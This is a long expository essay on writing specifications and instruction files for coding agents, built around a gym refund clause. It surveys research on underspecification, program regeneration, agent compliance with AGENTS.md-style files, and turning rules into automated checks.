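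Limits and exclusions are easy to forget because they concern what the drafter was not thinking about. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) prints the whole specification of a small program that prices orders, which handles this well by ruling out plausible wrong answers. An order from a place with no listed tax rate must produce an error, "not silently default to 0% tax", and an empty order must produce a total of zero and no error. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of widely used coding agents on 69 families of server-administration tasks, varying how clearly the instructions identified the target. Vague targets were the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, and hints about how much an action could affect made little difference. Naming what an agent may change is therefore safer than warning it that the work is delicate.

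Finally, the drafter records the reason for the rule. If the gym later finds a way to fill empty places within an hour, only someone who knows why the owner chose 24 hours will see that the limit can change. Agarwal and colleagues note that most archived change records are agents' descriptions of what changed and don't explain why.

A repaired clause 7 might look like this:

> 7a. A member who cancels a booking at least 24 hours before the class starts gets a full refund. The gym's local time applies, wherever the member is.
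>
> 7b. A member who cancels later gets no refund.
>
> 7c. If the gym cancels a class, every member who booked it gets a full refund, however short the notice.
>
> For example, if a class starts at 18:00 on Tuesday, a member who cancels at 18:00 on Monday gets a refund, and a member who cancels at 18:01 does not.
>
> These rules do not cover memberships or gift cards.
>
> The limit is 24 hours because instructors need a day to fill an empty place.

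The original had 13 words and this has about 100. Twelve clauses of this length would total about 1,200 words, which is more than a page but within the 1,500-word limit Monperrus proposes for a text that people will really read. The new version is still incomplete. On the weekend when the clocks go forward, 18:00 on Saturday is only 23 hours before 18:00 on Sunday, and the clause leaves unclear whether a member who cancels then gets a refund.

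### Finding the decisions a draft leaves open

The owner can only close gaps that somebody has noticed, and tests are a poor way to find them. A test of a cancellation made with 25 hours' notice passes whether late cancellers get half their money back or nothing. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 40 small programming tasks. Each task had one decision deliberately left open and two reference programs meant to differ only in that decision. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two programs.

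Asking a model to review the finished work was even less useful. Given the description, the tests and the code, a model named the planted open decision in 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui asked it to review the description alone, it named the decision in all 30, but it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that decision. The other points may have been real gaps too, but at that rate a gym owner with twelve clauses would face about eighty questions, many about things no member will ever notice.

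Mitsui's remedy is to turn each question into a concrete case. A model names an open point, writes two throwaway programs that handle it differently, looks for an input that should give different results, and runs both programs to confirm that it does. A person then sees the input with both results and picks one of the results. For clause 7, the question would be whether the member in Lisbon gets a refund, which the owner can answer without knowing how programs store time.

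This produced a usable case for the intended decision in 34 of the 40 tasks with one model and 36 with the other. When Mitsui gave the chosen cases to a model as instructions, all 210 programs it wrote handled them as the person had decided. A written rule did just as well if it stated exactly which inputs it covered. The written rules that failed had all left the model to decide how far they extended, which is a good argument for stating a clause's limits. But the programs were single functions, and Mitsui did not measure how long a person would take to make the choices.

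### One specification, many programs

More than one program can meet a specification, even one with no gaps. The MIT course notes *6.005 — Software Construction* give the example of a function that finds the position of a number that occurs exactly once in a list. A program that searches from the front and one that searches from the back both meet the specification, and users can't tell them apart. If the number may occur twice, the two programs can return different positions, so the specification must either define which one is correct or allow both.

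The chance of getting the intended program falls quickly as the specification leaves more decisions open. Suppose it leaves k decisions open and the agent picks the option the author intended with probability p each time. If the choices are independent, the chance that all of them match is p^k. With p = 0.95, this is 60% for 10 decisions and 36% for 20. For a 90% chance of getting the intended program, the author could leave at most two decisions open.

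In practice, the decisions are not independent. An agent's understanding of how gyms work affects many decisions at once, so an agent that mistakes single bookings for monthly memberships will get many of them wrong together. If each of 20 decisions is right 95% of the time, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from zero to 95%. It is 95% when the errors always occur in the same programs, and zero when each error occurs in a different twentieth of the programs, so that every program has one.

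The formula also treats every decision as equally difficult. If no agent would get eighteen of the decisions wrong and each of the other two has a 50% chance of matching, the average is still 95%, but the chance that all twenty match is only 25%. An author gains more by finding and settling those two than by writing pages about the other eighteen.

Generating a program again from a flawed description often produces the same behaviour, even when that behaviour is wrong. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had three models from 2025 write programs repeatedly from descriptions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On a set of beginner-level Python problems, all ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved alike in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. In 23% to 55% of tasks, a model's programs behaved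 alike but failed the original tests. One problem asked for the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number every time, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

So if an owner has the booking program rebuilt ten times by the same model and sees the same refunds each time, clause 7 may still be unclear. Rebuilding it with a different model is more likely to expose the guess. Mitsui cites a benchmark called Orchid, in which two programs written from an ambiguous description behaved differently on 28% of inputs when the same model wrote both, and on 57% when different models did.

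### Whether a detailed specification is already code

The objection to closing every open decision in a specification is that a text precise enough to determine the program is itself a program, and a badly written one. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, gave an early version of this objection in the late 1970s in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He doubted that instructing machines in English would make life easier for people, because people and machines have to communicate as well as do their own work, and changing the interface can increase the work of both kinds. The few simple rules of formal notation exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. On this view, English feels natural to programmers largely because they can write nonsense in it without noticing.

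Gabriella Gonzalez applied the argument to coding agents in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), an essay on the blog Haskell for all. Its main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that hands out tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited people to have an agent build the program from it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It lists database fields with their types, gives the formula for the delay before each retry, and includes whole procedures in pseudocode. It is a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. Yet when Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on the task of creating an empty repository.

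Gonzalez also points to YAML, a common format for settings files. Most programs that read YAML don't fully follow its specification, although it is very detailed and has an official set of tests. So a precise specification takes a lot of work to write and still doesn't guarantee a correct program. The Symphony trial is weaker evidence, since it was one attempt in one language. A text one-sixth the length of the code also saves a reader a lot of work, even if parts of it look like code.

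Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification, answers the slogan in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. He treats a specification as corresponding to the set of all programs that satisfy it, with code as one member of that set. Adding detail makes the set smaller. The specification is sufficient once its author would be happy with any program left in the set, assuming that whoever builds it acts in good faith. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether it multiplies by 1.6 or 1.609. If so, the request was precise enough, even though it left that decision and dozens of others open.

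In the calculation, k should therefore count only the open decisions that matter to the author. If the gym's owner would accept any answer to ten of the twenty open decisions, only the other ten can go wrong, and the chance of a satisfactory program rises from 36% to 60%. The author needs to settle only the decisions that matter to them, so they don't have to write a program in English.

But people don't always know which decisions those are. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, distinguish several reasons for leaving something out. A speaker may be indifferent, or may delegate the choice and trust the listener's judgement, though some choices would still be unacceptable. A speaker may also have a preference and expect the listener to infer it, or may discover the preference only on seeing the result. For example,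 the owner probably has no preference about the colour of the "cancel" button until an agent makes it the same grey as the background. These omissions all look the same to an agent reading the specification.

Wagner and colleagues also give the dispute a mathematical form. Let H be the average information, in bits, needed to single out one program from all those the author might have in mind. Code always fixes everything, so it costs H plus some redundancy R. A prose description has to carry only the information the author cares about, σ, but it costs an extra Δ because ordinary language was not made for describing programs. Its length is therefore at least σ + Δ, and prose can be shorter than code only if

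σ < H + R − Δ.

Suppose H is 1,000 bits, R is 200 and Δ is 400, so code takes 1,200 bits. An author who cares about 300 bits' worth of decisions might manage with 700 bits of prose, but beyond 800 bits' worth, code is at least as short. PROOF needed 500 pages to describe a charting library. That case belongs near the upper end because the rebuilt library had to pass all the tests of the original.

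Dijkstra and Gonzalez are therefore right about authors who care about nearly everything, and Wayne is right about the rest. The theorem doesn't show where the threshold lies for any real program. It is also only about length, and a shorter text in Python doesn't help a gym owner who can't read code. The theorem does support writing most clauses in prose and using a formula or table where exact values matter. Di Santi's pricing specification, for example, states in English that volume discounts exist, gives the discount levels in a table, and defines the tax as round((subtotal − discount) × tax rate).

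Examples and tests are also a formal part of a specification, and Wayne doubts that people who don't program will write them. He calls Cucumber a failed attempt to get business people to write them. The owner may be able to approve "18:01 on Monday, no refund" even if someone else writes it in a form a computer can run.

### How much implementation detail people include

Most advice about specifications is to describe what the system should do and leave out how to build it. Agarwal and colleagues found that most of the toolmakers they interviewed follow this rule and that both OpenSpec and Spec Kit tell users to follow it, but that users mostly don't. They had a language model judge 1,000 specification documents from their 266 repositories, and weighted the results to represent the whole sample. They estimate that 77.6% of the files contain implementation detail, and that in 58.2% it fills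 a section or more. Of the files with such detail, 75% name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

Users gave sensible reasons for this. One team specified how to build a feature wherever it thought the agent was weak. Another practitioner included the error codes of a company's internal services because no model could have guessed them. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that people often work out what they want while they design, so they can't finish the "what" before they start on the "how". They add that tools probably influence where people put the detail, since the share of specifications with implementation sections varies widely from tool to tool. While using Spec Kit, Böckeler was often unsure when to stay with behaviour and when to add technical detail, and the tool's documentation was inconsistent on this.

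The drawback is that the detail goes out of date sooner. Suppose the gym's specification names a function, `calculate_refund`, and an agent later splits it in two while tidying up. Members' refunds don't change, but the specification is now wrong, and the next agent may look for a function that no longer exists or create it again. Agarwal and colleagues infer that detail goes out of date sooner from the kinds of things the files name, but they did not measure how quickly this happened. They also expect some of the detail to become unnecessary as models improve, since people added it to make up for weak agents.

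One proposal is to separate the parts of a specification by how long each should last. Required behaviour goes into a living spec, while implementation sections are marked as belonging to one change. Conventions that apply to all work go into the shared instruction files, and the team records its reasons for important technical choices. In the gym example, the refund rule would stay in the specification for years, while a note about which file contains the payment code would last only until the agent finished the change.

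To decide whether a sentence belongs in the specification, it is better to ask whether it will last than whether it concerns "what" or "how". Monperrus advises that a sentence naming a data structure, a library or a language feature is probably too detailed. Di Santi's specification requires the program to store money as whole numbers of cents, and explains that this avoids the rounding errors computers make with decimal fractions. Monperrus's rule would exclude this requirement, but the reason for it will still apply when the code is rewritten.

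### Rebuilding programs from their specifications

If a specification contains everything its author cares about, people should be able to delete the program and have an agent rewrite it from the specification, and several people have tried this.

When Böckeler used Tessl to generate code repeatedly from a specification, the code varied. She kept making the specification more specific until the results became more repeatable, which reminded her how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification. She compared the code but did not report testing its behavior, so some of the variation may have been harmless, such as searching a list from the end instead of the start.

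Monperrus started with a 926-word specification, drafted by a language model, for a simple coding agent. Claude Code turned it into a working Python program without manual corrections. Monperrus then gave the same specification to the new program, which wrote another version of itself. He checked both versions by hand against the specification and concluded that the specification is the lasting product, because the program can be regenerated at any time. One run of each step, with no set of tests, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The new agent also sends its requests to an existing language model, so the ability to write the second version came mostly from that model, not from the specification. Since a model drafted the specification, the experiment couldn't show whether the text captured what a person had wanted.

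In Di Santi's much stricter experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs from the pricing specification and ten from a specification for deciding who may access what. It wrote each program without seeing the others, in a low-level language that people rarely read. Every pricing program passed all 1,013 of its test cases, and every access program passed all 1,020 of its own. Most of the test cases were random.

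This is good evidence that a precise text can replace the code of a small program. It also partly supports Gonzalez, because the pricing specification contains the formulas, and a programmer could turn it into code almost line by line. Ten passes out of ten do not rule out failures, because if 26% of such programs were faulty, ten in a row would still pass about one time in twenty. Neither program stores data between runs, whereas the booking service has to keep its members' bookings when an agent replaces the code. Di Santi did not test that, or what happens when somebody changes the specification.

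Regeneration can also test the specification. In *AfterVibe* (2026), a fresh model receives only the specification and writes the program. Wherever the result fails a check, another model adds to the specification. The system keeps the version with the best score, so the score can't fall, and because the attempts are noisy, part of any improvement may be luck. The model that repairs the specification also sees the original code, so, as with PROOF, it may copy the code's mistakes into the specification.

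In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) tried to gain confidence in a program without reading its code. Farchi specified transfers between bank accounts in English with some mathematics, then had ChatGPT look for ambiguities, prove that a transfer never changes the total amount of money in the bank, and write the code. The proof is that one account loses f and another gains f, so the total changes by −f + f = 0. Attempting the proof exposed several gaps in the specification, including that it never defined the "amount of money" in the system. The program then checked the total before and after every transfer, and the total never changed. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the code grew from 106 lines to 265, but the proof still held.

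The total can stay constant despite serious faults, however. When ChatGPT rewrote the specification in a formal notation, it dropped the rule that the sender must own the account the money comes from. Taking money from a stranger's account leaves the total unchanged, so the proof could not reveal the omission, and Farchi found it by reading. Farchi also acknowledges that nothing proves the code follows the specification, and that the same person wrote the specification and judged the results.

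The published rules also don't forbid a transfer from an account to itself. Suppose the account holds 100 euros and the owner transfers 30. A program that reads both balances first, then writes 70 for the sender and 130 for the recipient, leaves 130 euros in the account, which is 30 too many. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the two accounts are different. The check on the total would catch the error, but only when somebody made such a transfer.

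## Getting agents to read and follow the text

An agent can follow the gym's specification only if it has read it. A language model works from its context, the text it receives during a session, such as the user's request, loaded files, and the output of commands it has run. If the owner settles the late-cancellation rule over the phone and nobody writes it down, the agent will guess. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI kept moving decisions from chat threads and shared documents into the project's own files for this reason.

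### How a file gets into the context

The software that runs the model, such as Claude Code or Codex, loads some files at the start of every session. The agent opens other files only if it decides to. According to McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), Claude Code loaded a CLAUDE.md file in the project's top folder at the start, and one in a subfolder when the agent worked on that subfolder. It did not load AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md contained a line importing it, so rules that a team wrote in AGENTS.md could fail to reach the agent. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md only since 18 September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

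A specification in a separate file normally reaches the model only if a loaded file imports it or the agent opens it, and agents rarely open such files unprompted. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test by Yang, He and Zhou of whether agents follow open-source projects' rules about contributions made with AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3%). They might open a specification of the feature they are changing more often, since an agent fixing a bug has little reason to look for a contribution policy, but the rate would have to be much higher than 3% to be reliable.

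Loading the text doesn't guarantee obedience either. Some of those policies required the agent to refuse to contribute. None of the four models ever complied, even with the exact rule in the prompt, according to Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*

### When instructions conflict

If clause 7 sets a limit of 24 hours and the owner types "make it 48" into the chat, the agent has two contradictory instructions. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) put contradictory rules in different places and recorded which rule nine models obeyed. The system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), project files such as AGENTS.md, and the user's request tied for first place. Tool descriptions came next, followed by descriptions of skills, which are reusable procedures an agent can call up. The experiment used only four conflicts and older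 models, and three of the nine models did not show this exact order.

Because of the tie, the owner can't predict whether the agent will build the 48-hour limit and leave clause 7 as it was, or keep the 24 hours and surprise the owner. An instruction file should therefore state what to do in this case, for example "Propose a change to the clause before building anything that contradicts it." The ranking is also a reason to import the specification into a project file rather than package it as a skill.

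Existing code can also lead an agent away from the specification, although Huang and colleagues did not rank it. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied patterns already in the project, including poor ones. If forty functions in the booking program use the phone's clock, an agent adding another may do the same, whatever clause 7a requires.

Models also tend to follow rules less often when the rules go against their default behavior. Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules, and ran tasks with the rule removed to see what agents do by default. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, but every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, on rules that went against the defaults. The gap was larger, about 13 points, where a program could check the result. Most verdicts relied at least partly on a language model as judge,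 and a different judge agreed with only 62% of a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it, so a team learns more from testing rules that the agent would otherwise break.

### How often agents obey in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how well coding agents follow instruction files in ordinary development. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 repositories, and 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions applied. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a script to check each one. They could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

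Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This split is partly due to limited data, since a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% either every time or never.

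The scripts also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 71.3% tested what the instruction required. Some treated an example in the instruction as the rule itself, which made agents look less obedient than they were. Others passed any commit in which they found nothing relevant, which made agents look more obedient. The average is therefore rough, but if agents always follow some rules and never follow others, a team can find the ignored rules by checking a handful of commits for each one.

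Wording explains some of the difference. Tsuchida and colleagues added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks. The rule required every Python function the agent added or changed to have a particular comment. They worded the rule in four ways and counted the sessions in which every such function had the comment.

| Agent and model | Direct instruction | With a reason | "If you add or modify..." | "Never add or modify... without" |
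|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than the direct wording with every model, although the last row is too close to zero to mean much. The researchers suggest that agents overlook a conditional rule more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. They tested only one sentence of each kind, so the particular sentences, as well as the style, may have affected the results.

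Clause 7 still needs its condition, because the condition concerns what members do and the program has to contain it. The result applies to instructions about the agent's own work, where "Read the refund clauses before every change to the refund code" is likely to work better than "If you change the refund code, read the refund clauses." Teams also shouldn't expect giving a reason to improve compliance, since it made no difference with Opus 5 and lowered compliance with Sonnet 5. The specification includes the reason for the 24-hour limit for human readers, not for the agent.

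### Obeying a text and solving more tasks

Researchers have more often studied whether instruction files help agents finish their tasks than whether agents follow the files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested four agents on two sets of tasks. The researchers built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real bug reports from popular projects without such files. The agents attempted every task without an instruction file and with one written by a model. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. An agent succeeded if its code passed the task's tests.

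The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average, but if the files made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.21). The model-written files lowered success by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, and chance could easily explain those results too. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), which is some evidence for having people write the text. Model-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

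The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But a file can have full authority over how agents work without improving their success rate. Using uv does not make a bug easier to fix, and the tests for a bug fix do not check which package tool the agent used.

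The experiment also can't show what happens without a specification, because every agent received a detailed description of its task, including the expected behaviour. Only the standing guidance varied. In the gym's case, that would be like giving every agent clause 7 and testing whether it also helps to tell them how the project is organised. The guidance helped little. Most of the guidance files contained an overview of the code, but agents given them took about as many steps as the others, or more, to reach the files they needed to change. Agents can find code by searching for it, but they can't find a decision that the owner never wrote down.

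*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of giving agents written guidance. Claude Code and Codex attempted 17 real changes from three Python projects with no guidance, with the whole instruction file always loaded, or with a set of files to open on demand and a hint to consult them. Across 288 scored runs, Claude Code's pass rate was 53.3% without guidance and 55.6% with either kind. Codex's was 58.8% without guidance, 56.9% with the loaded file and 52.9% with the files on demand. The experiment was so small that even a true difference of 30 percentage points would have had only a 57% chance of being statistically significant.

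Khatri examined four attempts that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge, but that seems only partly right. One task required the program to renew login tokens before they expired, and the agent instead made it retry after a failure. Another attempt failed over the exact conditions under which the program should reject certain arguments. A clause could have stated either requirement, but the instruction files mostly covered style and architecture and included neither.

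One warning did change how an agent worked. In a project whose file mentioned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with the file loaded, and 1.67 times with the text available on demand. Its average time fell by about a quarter. Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, but it is plausible that an agent would run the suite less often after being told it is slow.

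Two other studies found benefits. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex repeat 124 small changes from ten repositories with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 28.6% lower and the model's median output was 16.6% shorter. They did not measure whether the code was correct. Each task changed at most 100 lines, and they chose files that described both the project's structure and its conventions. This may be why they found savings where Gloaguen and colleagues found extra costs.

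In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model invent small bugs in a project, try to fix them using the current guidance, and revise the guidance wherever the attempts fell short. After three to five rounds, a small open model solved 33.0% of its tasks with the revised guidance, 28.3% with the original and 25.5% with none. The gain came from producing a usable change more often, since about 59% of usable changes were correct in each of the three conditions. No person wrote the guidance, but the method would also work for human writers, who could try their text on a few invented tasks and repair the sentences that failed.

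### Length, position and long sessions

People often advise keeping instruction files short and putting important rules near the top or bottom. McMillan tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file required every new or changed function to begin with a marker comment. Without the file, the models wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so the file was the cause wherever the comment appeared. McMillan then varied one feature of the file at a time, with 50 sessions for each version.

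| What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom in five steps | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two plus files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Chance could explain each of these differences. A further analysis favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, McMillan could rule out only effects of more than about six points. The contradictory rule was fairly mild, since it discouraged comments inside functions without mentioning the marker.

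The coding task mattered far more. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when they built a new analytics page, but to 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. This fits the idea that existing code makes agents less likely to follow the rules, though the two tasks differed in many other ways.

Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code in a session. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so an agent with a 70% chance starts with odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. After ten more functions, its odds are 2.33 × 0.944^10 = 1.31, which is a 57% chance. The actual decline was less regular. In sessions where the agent missed the comment, it typically first did so at the fourth function, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan found the pattern while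 exploring the data, so it needs repeating. If it holds, an agent that builds the gym's refunds, waiting list and emails in one long session is more likely to neglect a rule by the end than at the start.

### OpenAI's million lines

Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write no code. Over five months, Codex produced about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. The engineers described tasks and set acceptance criteria. They could review the changes but did not have to, and over time they handed almost all reviewing to other agents.

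At first the team put its guidance into one big AGENTS.md, which an agent had drafted. Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed:

- The file took up space in the context that the agent needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents, so it missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones.
- With so many rules marked as important, none stood out, and agents fell back on copying nearby code.
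- The rules went out of date quickly. Agents could not tell which ones still applied, and people stopped maintaining them.
- Nobody could easily check a single mass of text by machine to see whether it was complete, current and properly linked, or who was responsible for each part.

The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of roughly 100 lines that works as a table of contents. They put the details in a folder of documents, including product specifications, design decisions with their verification status, plans with progress logs, and quality grades for each part of the system. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to one another and have the right structure.

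McMillan's results seem to contradict this account, because a file of 500 lines worked as well as one of 25. But Lopopolo does not give the length of the file that failed, and compares it to a 1,000-page manual, so it may have been far longer than any McMillan tried. McMillan also scored only one simple rule, and an agent that has to apply fifty rules at once might drop some.

McMillan's experiment is relevant only to the first two of Lopopolo's reasons, which concern the model's attention. The other two concern maintenance and could apply even to a 200-line file that nobody has checked for months. Lopopolo's account is also a single report from the company that sells the agent. It has no comparison group, and the team changed many other things over the same months. The evidence therefore supports short files mainly because people can keep them correct, and it does not show that a model stops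 noticing rules after the first hundred lines.

A map helps only if the agent opens the documents it points to. Lopopolo doesn't report how often the agents did, and the 12 runs out of 347 are a reason for caution. The gym can avoid the problem by having its instruction file import all twelve clauses in full into every session. They come to about 1,200 words, well within the range of lengths that McMillan and Gloaguen et al. studied without finding harm. A company with 50 such pages can't comfortably do that, but it could put a small instruction file in the folder that holds the refund code and have that file import the refund clauses, which would then load whenever an agent works there.

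### Turning rules into checks

When a written rule wasn't enough, Lopopolo's team would "promote the rule into code". For example, they divided each part of the product into layers and allowed each layer to depend only on certain others. Linters, which are programs that scan code for forbidden patterns, rejected any change that broke this rule. Because the agents had written the linters specially for the project, the error messages could include instructions for fixing the problem, which the agent then received just when it needed them.

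Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated this step and measured the result. ContextCov is a tool that uses language models to split an instruction file into separate rules and write a check for each. The kind of check depends on the rule:

- For a rule about commands, such as "never use npm", it places a small program in front of the real one. When the agent types the forbidden command, this program blocks it and displays the rule.
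- For a rule about how to write code, it searches the structure of each file for the forbidden pattern.
- For a rule about which parts may depend on which, it builds a graph of the connections and looks for forbidden ones.
- For a rule that depends on meaning, it asks a language model for an opinion and only issues a warning.

Sharma tested this on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks with GPT-5.2. One group of agents worked from the instruction file alone, a second also received criticism from another language model, and a third received the file and the results of ContextCov's checks.

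| Feedback during the work | Final changes with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Criticism from a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The comparison of violations favours ContextCov, because Sharma scored all three groups with the same checks that the third group had been allowed to use to correct its work. It shows that agents will fix what a check reports, but not how well they followed the rules as a person would read them. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in the existing code, they found that 82.8% were real. A model had also written the instruction files from the projects' existing documents.

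The official tests for the tasks give fairer evidence, since neither ContextCov nor the agents could influence them. The agents with checks solved 13 more tasks than those with the file alone, a modest gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.031). The checks at least did not reduce the number of tasks solved, though they raised the average time per task from about 5.5 minutes to 7. The critic's poor result also matters, because asking a second model to review the work against the rules is the easiest alternative to writing checks.

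Many rules are hard to turn into automatic checks. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions and obtained accepted scripts for 4,123 of them. If 71.3% of those scripts were right, as in their sample, about 2,900 instructions had a working check, or roughly a fifth. Better tools would raise that share. Checking the agent's commands would too, because the researchers looked only at the contents of commits, which don't show whether the agent followed an instruction to run the linter. The gym wouldn't have to rely on that instruction if its server ran the linter on every change.

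### Deciding which rules to check

A team can sort its rules in this order.

1. Split the text until an agent could break each rule separately. "Test your work and keep emails friendly" is two rules.
2. Try a few typical tasks without the rule. If agents do the right thing anyway, leave it out of the instruction file. A requirement that the owner cares about stays in the specification regardless, since the next model may behave differently.
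3. Work out what evidence a violation would leave: a command, a pattern in the code, a forbidden connection, or wrong behaviour when the program runs. If there would be evidence, and a violation would be costly or agents have already committed one, write a check.
4. Try the check on a case that obeys the rule, a case that breaks it, and a case unlike any example in the rule's wording. The third catches the most common fault that Voria and colleagues found. Then run it on the existing code and read what it reports.
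5. Let the check block a change only if every case it reports is clearly a violation. Otherwise have it issue a warning. Put the rule and the remedy in the message.
6. Keep the remaining rules as prose, worded as direct instructions, and have a person read samples of the results. If agents keep breaking one of these rules, rewrite it more precisely and return to the third step.

For the gym, the result might look like this:

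| Rule | Evidence of a violation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A member who cancels at least 24 hours ahead gets a full refund | The program refuses a refund, or pays one too late | Tests at exactly 24 hours and one minute less |
| Run the tests before you finish | None in the finished files | The server runs them on every change |
| Only the payments module may contact the payment provider | A connection from another module | A check that blocks the change |
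| Write to members in a friendly tone | Only a reader can tell | Prose, with a person reading some of the emails |

The first rule stays in the specification after it has tests, and if a test contradicts clause 7a, the team corrects the test.

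## Linking clauses to the artifacts that carry them out

Before the gym's owner changes the limit in clause 7a from 24 hours to 48, someone has to find every place that depends on it: the code for the website and the phone app, several tests, the help page and the cancellation email.

A trace link is a recorded connection between a clause and something outside the specification. Forward links lead from the clause to the code, tests and documents that carry it out. Backward links lead to the clause's origin, such as the conversation where the owner decided on it or a law that requires it. Requirements traceability is the practice of keeping both kinds of link. Standards for safety-critical software in cars, aircraft and medical devices require it, and researchers had studied it for decades before coding agents existed.

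### Where a clause came from

In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) drew on studies of more than 100 practitioners and found that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from inadequate backward links. According to the summary of this work in *Why don't we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023), people often could not locate or reach the sources of a requirement, and small teams with clear responsibilities had less trouble.

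Backward links are also harder to rebuild than forward links, because an engineer can recover lost forward links by searching the code but won't find the owner's reasons there.

In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 67 publications and interviewed ten practitioners about what backward links are for. Seven mentioned going back to a requirement's origin to get its context, clear up an ambiguity or judge its importance. Three mentioned recalling past decisions, and two mentioned finding somebody who could answer a question. Consultants saw more uses for the links than people who worked inside a single project, perhaps because clients tend to call in consultants after something has gone wrong.

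People who work with coding agents often state an intention for the first time in a chat. Suppose the owner's first words about refunds were, "Don't refund people who drop out the same day, the instructors can't fill the places." The agent drafted a clause that denies refunds for cancellations made less than 24 hours before a class, and the owner approved it. A member then cancels at 20:00 on Monday for a class at 18:00 on Tuesday. The owner's sentence would allow a refund because she cancelled the day before, but she is not due one under the clause because she gave only 22 hours' notice.

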